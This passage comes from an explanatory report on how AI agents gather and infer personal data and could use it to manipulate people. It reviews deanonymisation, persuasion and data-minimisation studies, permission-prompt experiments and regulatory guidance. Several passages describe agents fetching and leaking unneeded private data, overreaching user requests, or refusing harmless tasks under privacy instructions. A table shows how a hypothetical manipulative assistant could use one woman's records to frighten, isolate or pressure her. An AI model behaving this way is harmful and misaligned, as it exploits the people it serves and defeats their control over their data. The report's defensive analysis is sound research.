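An attacker can respond by accepting only the matches they are most confident in. Lermen and colleagues estimate that their method would still find about 9% of the people who have a match, at 90% precision, even if only one person in 10,000 had one. This seems too optimistic, because it requires *f* to be about one in a million and they tested only 5,000 people without a match. Even if the method made no mistakes on those 5,000, the true value of *f* could be as high as 0.06%, in which case more than 98% of the method's matches would be wrong.

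Wrong matches give some protection, as wrong details did in the phishing experiments, but they can also lead a manipulator to a bystander.

### From identity to influence

An agent can know who someone is without knowing what would change their mind. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, tested whether a person's history helps a model predict that. The test drew on posts from r/ChangeMyView, the forum used in the covert Reddit trial. A model saw a post and a reply, sometimes with a profile drawn from the poster's earlier posts, and predicted whether the reply had changed the poster's mind.

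Without a profile, Llama 3.3 70B ranked a successful reply above an unsuccessful one 65.4% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. A profile written by a model trained for this task raised the figure to 68.3%. With GPT-4o mini as the predictor, the same kind of profile lowered accuracy from 64.2% to 63.0%. On a second measure, which combines precision and recall, the trained model's profiles raised the scores of all three models in the study, and profiles limited to demographic facts always did worse than the trained model's.

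Park and colleagues also scored how useful each old post was for prediction. Any two models had only about one of their five most useful posts in common. Different models may exploit different facts, in which case a rule could not list in advance which facts to withhold. Or the scores may be mostly noise, which would mean that the posts contain little information about what persuades people.

Results on persuasion are also mixed. On *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of persuasive dialogues, models persuaded clients more successfully when they had the client's profile or inferred one from the conversation. By contrast, the covert trial in *Can AI Change Your View?* found almost no gain from inferred traits.

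The evidence is stronger for deception. In the Braunschweig phishing experiment, clicks nearly doubled when messages drew on profiles from web searches. Those profiles contained mostly professional facts, while the dossiers by Paleka and colleagues included much more private information. One volunteer wrote that a comparison of two relationship timelines "reveals infidelity I thought was well hidden", and another was surprised that the agent had found out about his father's disappearance. A blackmailer could directly use the evidence of infidelity, and a fraudster could base a false appeal on the father's disappearance. But the researchers measured only how accurate and upsetting the dossiers were, not whether someone could use them to manipulate their subjects.

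### What deleting a broker record would have changed

None of these researchers ran the same test with and without brokers' data, but the material the models used gives a good idea of how much deletion could have mattered.

| Test | What the model worked from | Likely effect of deleting broker records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Khan and colleagues | The person's own posts | None |
| Lermen and colleagues, agent | Posts and web search | Small |
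| Lermen and colleagues, four stages | Posts and LinkedIn profiles | None |
| Ko and colleagues, films | Ratings | None |
| Ko and colleagues, searches | Search histories, directories, institutions' web pages | Small |
| Wen and Li | Interviews, web search, training data | Small |
| Iyyer | One text and training data | None |
| Paleka and colleagues | Any source open to the public | Possibly some loss of addresses and relatives |

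The dossier agent is the most likely exception, because anyone can use people-search sites. Even in that case, deletion would not have hidden everything, since the agent worked out one volunteer's street and house number from the name of the family's email domain.

The share of cases in which an agent finds an equally good substitute, *s*, therefore seems high for facts such as a person's employer, job and relatives, at least for people with many public traces. The laws exempt public information, so many of those traces remain. The tests provide much less evidence about the other data that brokers sell. None of them involved rebuilding a shopping history or a phone's location trail, which usually have no public copy. If a broker deletes the record of Carol's trips to a dialysis centre, an agent may have to find her in a patients' forum to learn the same thing.

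Brokers also sell lists of targets, such as recent widows, whereas most of these tests began with one person or account. An agent could compile a similar list from obituaries, but none of these studies measured how complete or expensive it would be.

In a simple, direct test, researchers could run the dossier agent on volunteers twice, once with access to people-search sites and purchased records and once without, and count how many of its answers changed. Asking separately about addresses, health, debts and recent purchases would let them estimate *s* for each kind of fact.

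### Defences that remain

Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms limit how fast programs can download user data, detect automated scraping and restrict bulk exports. They did not test these measures. Such limits would probably work best against mass matching, which needs tens of thousands of profiles. An agent researching one person opens only a few pages, much as a human reader would. Deleting posts also does not remove what a model has already learned from them.

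Removing pages from search results might do more against agents that investigate one person. Paleka and colleagues recall that in 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Google to delist an old newspaper notice about a man's debt, although the notice was public. In Wen and Li's test, the best set-up found a page naming the right person for only 53.3% of interviews, but once such a page appeared, agents identified the person 91.2% of the time. Hiding the page would therefore stop many identifications, but it would leave about half of those by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which often had the answer before they searched.

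People can also rewrite their text before posting it, and organisations can do the same before publishing records. Wen and Li tried several methods on 143 interviews that at least one model had already solved. The table gives the average success rate across 12 set-ups.

| Defence | People identified |
| --- | --- |
| None | 75.1% |
| Mask names, places and similar items | 62.0% |
| Mask them and paraphrase the rest | 45.9% |
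| Remove phrases that a trained model marks as identifying | 35.1% |
| Replace personal details with false ones | 34.2% |
| Leave the text alone and tell the model to protect privacy | 21.6% |

Masking, which is common practice, left 85.3% of the people identifiable by at least one set-up. Ordinary phrases revealed who they were, such as a description of a role together with a project and a time span. Adding false details protected people better, although some models detected the contradictions and treated them as errors in the transcript. False details also create a problem for the writer, who can't, for example, invent a different illness in a patients' forum and still get useful advice.

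The privacy instruction worked best on average, but its effect varied the most between models. Two models stopped identifying anyone, while one still identified 58.0% of the people. When a model declined to name anyone, it had already retrieved the right name in 37% of cases and still described the person's distinguishing details in 58%. An assistant that withholds what it has found could still use it in a later message.

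Such an instruction can also interfere with ordinary work. When nobody had asked Ko and colleagues' agents to identify anyone, the instruction cut Claude 4.5's matches from 77% of cases to 7% and lowered its task score only from 0.97 to 0.92. When a user named a customer and asked for that person's anonymous record, its matches fell from 98% to 3%, but its task score fell from 0.99 to 0.45. Some loss was unavoidable, because finding the record was part of the task. But GPT-5's matches fell nearly as much, from 85% to 2%, while its score fell only from 0.87 to 0.82. A model can apparently refuse to identify someone and still do most of the remaining work.

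A criminal would leave the instruction out. If a commercial model refused, the criminal could download one of the open models that performed about as well in Wen and Li's test. Lermen and colleagues also doubt that providers can reliably detect such misuse, since summarising and comparing profiles are ordinary tasks. Refusals are more useful where a lawful company or a user's own assistant might identify people without anyone deciding that it should.

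## Tests of limiting what agents can read, remember and ask

Carol Dembski's assistant can see that she is meeting the estate lawyer on Thursday because she has connected it to her calendar. No broker sold that fact and no public page contains it, so the most direct protection is to limit what the assistant can read. Researchers have found that agents often collect more personal data than a task requires, and that instructing them to collect less removes only part of the excess. Technical limits can remove more, but they sometimes prevent the agent from completing the task. None of the benchmarks below measures manipulation itself.

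### How agents reach personal data

A user can connect an account, such as email or a bank, which the agent can query whenever it needs to. Many products do this through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for linking agents to tools and data. Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues found in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) that 16 of 22 leading technology and AI companies use the protocol in their own products. A user can also open a folder of files to the agent, or let it use a browser already logged in to their accounts. Yu, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Minim* (2026) that many agents that work on a screen send its whole contents to a remote model, including private notifications and login codes. Devices supply location, sound or, as in the virtual-reality trial, heart rate. Many assistants also store notes from earlier conversations and read them in later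 ones.

The computer security principle of least privilege applies data minimisation to programs by giving each one only the access its task requires. An operator can apply it to an AI agent by blocking access, so that a request for calendar data fails or returns only free times. The operator can also leave the calendar open and tell the model to ignore what it doesn't need, but this works only if the model follows the instruction. A block still works if the model misjudges the task or an attacker takes control of the model, as long as the model can't get the same data another way.

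Privacy researchers have mostly studied whether an agent passes data to somebody else. But a manipulative agent only needs to read the data to be able to exploit it. An assistant that has seen the lawyer's name can use it in its next sentence to Carol without disclosing anything to a third party.

### What agents collect when nothing stops them

Early tests asked models whether sharing a certain fact would be acceptable in a certain situation. *PrivacyLens* (Shao et al., 2024) instead had agents carry out tasks in a simulated, text-only setting. It found that a model's answers about privacy poorly predict what it does as an agent. Later benchmarks have increasingly tested actions.

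*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) ran agents on working copies of a forum, an online shop and a software development site. Each of the 246 tasks came with a chat, email thread or set of notes that mixed facts the agent needed with private facts it didn't. In one task, an agent had to approve a piece of code after reading a chat that also mentioned a colleague's upcoming absence, and it wrote about the absence in its public comment.

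Agents based on three GPT-4 models revealed unneeded private facts in 25% to 46% of tasks, and those based on Llama and Claude models did so in 10% to 12%. A detailed privacy instruction with worked examples lowered the rates to between 6% and 18%. It also lowered the task completion rate by two to six percentage points, mostly because agents refused harmless requests.

The improvement was very uneven. The number of tasks in which at least one agent revealed something fell by 89, from 162 to 73, and new forum posts accounted for 71 of that drop. Comments on the software site didn't improve at all.

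AgentDAM gave the agents the private facts, so it couldn't show what they would have looked up themselves. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,182 invented tasks in fields such as healthcare, finance and customer support. In one, an agent needed two blood test results from a patient's record. It could request only those two fields or the whole record, which included the patient's national identity number and home address. Every task was possible without the extra data, and nobody tried to trick the agents.

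All ten agents fetched data they didn't need, in 7% of cases for the smallest Llama model and 52% for Claude Sonnet 4. Agents that completed more tasks generally fetched more unneeded data, but GPT-5.1 completed slightly more tasks than GPT-4.1 and fetched unneeded data less often (21% of cases against 28%).

Agents can also reveal personal details in what they send to outside services. Li and Xu (2026), in *ToolMinimize*, gave three older models 20 everyday requests and found unneeded personal details in 81% to 88% of the models' tool calls. In one call, a model sent a weather service a clinic's street address and the time of a cardiology appointment, when the city's name would have been enough.

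| Benchmark | What counts as a failure | No privacy instruction | With a privacy instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zharmagambetov and colleagues | The agent reveals an unneeded private fact | 10–46% of tasks | 6–18% |
| Zhang, Han and colleagues | The agent fetches unneeded data | 7–52% of cases | 7–36% (five of the ten agents) |
| Li and Xu | A call to a tool includes unneeded details | 81–88% of calls | 36–76% |

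The middle row is the most relevant to manipulation because it measures what the agent learns. The instruction removed 24% to 43% of the failures in the five agents that Zhang, Han and colleagues retested. This would put *r*, the formula's term for the share of approaches in which a restriction removes the data, well below one half. The tested agents had no goal that gave them a reason to look for someone's weaknesses, so *r* could be lower still for a manipulative agent.

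The wording of a request also affects how much an agent looks up. In *OverAct*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven recent models 720 requests in areas such as banking, healthcare and email, and recorded which tools they called. The models called 1.2 to 2.4 times as many tools as the requests strictly required. They called almost no extra tools when requests were precise, but about 2.7 times the necessary number when requests were vague.

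The researchers suggest that models behave as if missing a needed fact were much worse than fetching an unneeded one. Some of the extra calls may also be useful, because the benchmark relies on a very literal reading of requests. People who reviewed 340 of the extra calls considered 71% unwanted, 17% neutral and 12% wanted.

A good score on one of these benchmarks doesn't mean an agent is safe overall. According to the survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), data can leak at any step of an agent's work, but each benchmark it reviewed tests only one route. The benchmarks in the table also don't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

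### Passing on only what a task needs

A designer can put a separate component between the model and the data rather than rely on the model to restrain itself. In an early design, *AirGapAgent* (2024), one part uses the user's request to decide which facts the task needs, and another part deals with the third party using only those facts. The system selects the facts before the third party can influence the choice, so a restaurant's booking system can't persuade the agent to reveal the user's medical history.

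Yu and colleagues put their filter on the user's device. The filter scores each item on the screen for how sensitive it is and how much the task needs it, then removes sensitive, unneeded items before the remote model receives the screen. In their tests, it greatly reduced leaks and preserved what the agent needed to act.

Both designs limit what the agent learns, so they could limit manipulation by the agent itself. Li and Xu's filter works later, rewriting what the agent sends to tools, for example by replacing a hospital's address with a city. This would hide Carol's illness from a weather service, but a manipulative agent would already know about it.

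Li and Xu report that their filter reduced exposure by 81% to 92% across 307 calls and left every task valid, meaning that the rewritten calls still had the right format and the required fields. When they ran 20 requests to the end, only 16 gave an equivalent result. The other four involved maps, and the filter had removed addresses they needed. The reductions count only data the filter recognised, and its standard version missed more than half of direct identifiers such as email addresses and phone numbers.

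Other researchers have also found that a safeguard's effectiveness depends on where it acts. Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GapLeak*, found that telling web agents to use only authorised sources helped partly but lowered task success, whereas a check just before submission removed over 96% of unauthorised disclosures. Zharmagambetov and colleagues asked a model to remove unneeded facts before the agent started, but the results were unsatisfactory.

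A filter has to judge what the task requires, which agents often get wrong. When Zhang, Wan and colleagues gave models an exact list of permitted tools, the models stopped calling unnecessary tools and still called 95% of the ones they needed. The list was only part of the instructions, so models can follow a limit if it is specific enough. But the researchers already knew which tools each request needed. When they added unnecessary tools to the list, the models called more of them, roughly in proportion to the number added.

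Another method tested doesn't require the answer in advance. A model had to justify each planned tool call using the user's own words, then delete the calls it couldn't justify. This cut unneeded access to personal data by 43%, but the share of necessary tools the model called also fell, from 94% to 89%. Requiring justifications without the deletion step made things slightly worse, apparently because the models treated a stated reason as permission.

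### Booking a medical appointment

Suppose Carol asks her assistant to book a morning follow-up visit with her kidney specialist next week. The table compares what the assistant might be able to open with what a strict filter would pass on. A real clinic might ask for more.

| Source | What the assistant could open | What the booking needs | How a manipulative agent could use the rest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
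| Identity | Name, date of birth, Social Security number | Name and date of birth | Prove that it "knows" her |
| Contacts | Her details and her son's | One phone number | Learn whom to steer her away from |
| Calendar | Every entry, with titles and guests | Free mornings next week | Time a message to the lawyer's meeting |
| Health record | Diagnoses, test results, drugs | The specialist's name and "follow-up visit" | Frighten her with a test result |
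| Insurance | Policy number, past claims | Policy number | Invent a problem with a real claim |
| Email | The whole inbox | Nothing | Copy the lawyer's style |
| Bank account | Balance and payments | Nothing | Decide how much to ask for |
| Stored memory | Prefers mornings, is embarrassed about a late tax payment | Prefers mornings | Use her embarrassment to pressure her |

In most rows, the filter could remove the material most useful to a manipulator without affecting the booking. A list of Carol's free mornings works just as well as a list of everything she is doing. Removing those details is a much better tradeoff than withholding her address from a map service.

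But the filter can't hide everything, because the assistant needs the specialist's name to make the booking, and the name alone suggests that Carol has kidney disease. The necessary information also depends on her request. If she asked for a visit after her next blood test, the assistant would need the date of the test but not the result. If she asked for a taxi, the driver would need the clinic's address.

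The assistant should also limit what it writes down. In Li and Xu's tests, all three models put a therapist's full name in the title of a calendar entry for couples counselling. If Carol's assistant labels the visit "Appointment", any other agent that later reads her calendar will learn less. The assistant should also lose access to her insurance details once the booking is complete, so that it doesn't carry them into a task that doesn't need them.

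### Whether people choose permissions carefully

Many products leave such decisions to users, who approve actions one at a time. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission prompts from its coding agent. Most of these prompts are probably for harmless actions, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

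The testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands, while an automated check blocked 89% of them. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers also had less to lose than real users, because they weren't working on their own projects. Still, the fall within sessions suggests that people pay less attention as prompts accumulate.

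Other evidence supports this. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners describe clicking through familiar prompts and becoming less careful over time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents that work with files. Of these reports, 80 involved actions that users had set the agent to approve automatically, and 31 involved prompts that didn't make clear what the action would do. A few reports fall into both groups.

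*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether setting rules in advance helps protect users from agents that overstep. Its 113 participants, who had no professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, and another relied on automated review. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and opening private information.

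The share of overreaching actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower in the group with rules than in the group that approved each action, and 14.5 points lower than with automated review. Participants with rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. About 60% of the overreaching actions in this group went ahead, and participants personally approved 133 of those 148. The experiment doesn't show why people with rules approved more. They may have felt that the rules were already protecting them.

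These studies mostly concern single actions, and several concern coding. A user who connects an inbox, by contrast, may do it once and never see another prompt when the assistant reads a message. The studies don't show how carefully people make that first decision. Automated checks may not help much either. Anthropic's targets actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's environment, which doesn't include reading one more of Carol's emails.

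### What an agent can learn by asking

Permission settings don't cover what a user chooses to tell an agent. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 502 people talked to chatbots. Chatbots instructed to elicit personal information obtained more of it than ordinary chatbots did. The most effective ones used the social side of conversation, and people saw little risk in talking to them.

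An agent that can't access Carol's bank account could therefore ask how she is managing since her husband died. Her answer would substitute for the restricted data, so *s* in the formula rises. But unlike reading her data, asking requires Carol to be talking to the agent already, and she may refuse to answer or become suspicious of the question. Limits on access therefore protect her best before the conversation starts, when a manipulator is choosing whom to contact, when to contact them and what to say first.

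An agent can also infer facts that nobody told it. Staab and colleagues' *Beyond Memorization* warned that chatbots could work out personal details by asking seemingly harmless questions. In a demonstration by Kochar and colleagues, a user ran eight ordinary searches, including ones about the side effects of a diabetes drug, food benefits and signs of anxiety. The system used them to profile the user's health, finances, housing, mental health and employment.

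When the user opted out of profiling, the system stopped storing its inferences about the user but still made them, so an agent could use them in the same conversation. The demonstration didn't test whether the inferences were right. For example, someone who searches for signs of anxiety may be worried about a friend rather than anxious themselves.

An agent allowed to read one kind of data can infer another from it. In one type of PrivacyPeek task, an agent could open itemised purchases that it didn't need and infer from them that a customer was pregnant. When the researchers questioned the agents after tasks of this type, the agents revealed the sensitive inference in 53% of cases on average. A filter that removes Carol's diagnosis but leaves her grocery orders might do little to protect her.

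### Memory and advertising

Stored memory lets an agent use a passing remark for months. It also gives companies a commercial reason to keep conversations. Kochar and colleagues examined the privacy policies, help pages and developer documents for 30 AI products in October 2026. Only 14 of the 29 relevant products let users opt out of having their data sold or shared for advertising. Seven of 29 let them opt out of its use for analytics or product improvement, and six of 30 let them opt out of review by the company's staff or contractors. The audit covered only companies' documentation, so it doesn't show whether the settings work.

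Temporary modes don't always delete conversations immediately. According to the audit, Anthropic keeps Claude's incognito chats for 30 days, Google Gemini's temporary chats for 72 hours, and Perplexity its incognito threads for 24 hours. Only 40% of all the settings in the audit came with a description of their default.

ChatGPT already shows adverts. Kochar and colleagues report that, according to OpenAI, an internal system selects the adverts, and advertisers receive neither conversation text nor memories. This keeps Carol's remarks from the company selling her an annuity, but it doesn't protect her from the system that selects the advert, because that system belongs to the company that holds the conversation. Advertisers can also install an OpenAI script on their websites that reports page views and purchases. Observations of Chrome on Android phones suggest that OpenAI could link these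 events to ChatGPT accounts, but don't show that it does.

Showing Carol an annuity advert because she asked about annuities is ordinary personalisation. It would become manipulation if a system had learned to show the advert just after she wrote about feeling lonely. An opt-out from the sale of data wouldn't prevent that, because the company could do it without selling her data. Limiting what the company may use the conversation for would address it more directly.

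Another of Kochar and colleagues' prototypes lets a user keep an archive of old conversations that the assistant can't recall in new ones. Carol could then look up what she wrote about her taxes in the spring, but the assistant couldn't use it to persuade her when she asks about annuities in the autumn.

### What regulators ask for

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, addresses excessive access most directly. In *Data protection and privacy risks*, it tells organisations not to give agents access to information just because it might be useful later. It says organisations will need access management tools, which it compares to least privilege. It also asks them to assess whether an agent might infer sensitive facts, such as someone's health, even if its task doesn't involve them. Some of the companies and experts the ICO consulted objected that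 agents with too little data would be much less useful.

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, gives more practical detail in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), which lists measures such as access policies, filters on data streams, separate compartments for memory, strict retention periods and lists of approved services. The AEPD wrote it for organisations that use agents to process personal data, and it doesn't cover home use. It therefore applies more clearly to the school where Carol works than to the assistant she uses in her kitchen, though the AEPD notes that home use may also carry legal duties.

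The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, is preparing guidelines on how its data protection treaty applies to language models and agents. Its *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026) proposes four steps: identify the risks, assess them, reduce them and keep monitoring them. Under the draft, completing an assessment doesn't make a use of data lawful, and an organisation should redesign a system or not use it if the risks are incompatible with the treaty.

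All three documents explain how existing law applies to agents and add no penalties. To punish a company for giving an agent too much access, a regulator would have to rely on the underlying law, such as GDPR's minimisation rule. It is unclear whether any regulator has done so. California, Colorado and Connecticut have taken action over Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that tells websites not to sell or share the user's data, but it was designed for websites.

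A browser's privacy signal doesn't transfer easily to agents. A browser can attach the signal to every request, but an assistant may pass a task to a second agent, which passes it to a third. Kochar and colleagues give the example of a travel booking in which the user's name and dates reach a travel agent, a hotel agent and a booking system. The user may know only about the first assistant, and today's agent systems generally have no built-in way to pass on privacy choices.

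### Whom these limits bind

Limits on access can restrain a company's agent, but the company usually sets them. If a retailer defines its agent's task as increasing sales, even a strict filter could give the agent everything the retailer has recorded about a customer's purchases. Zhang, Han and colleagues recommend that the people responsible for a task, not the agent, set its limits together with a privacy reviewer or similar expert. Even then, the limits would reduce manipulation only if the reviewer could reject the task's purpose as well as individual data fields.

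Limiting data access is more promising for Carol's own assistant. She wants it to book her appointment without exposing her to fraud, and its provider usually wants the same, though advertising can give the provider a conflicting incentive. Blocking the assistant's access to her data also protects her if an attacker hijacks it. A filter on her own device would even give her some protection from a curious provider, because the remote model would never receive the blocked data.

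Access limits don't restrict a criminal's own agent, because the criminal sets its permissions. They affect the criminal only when that agent tries to get information from someone else's agent, such as Carol's assistant or her pharmacy's support agent, because it can't extract data the other agent can't open.
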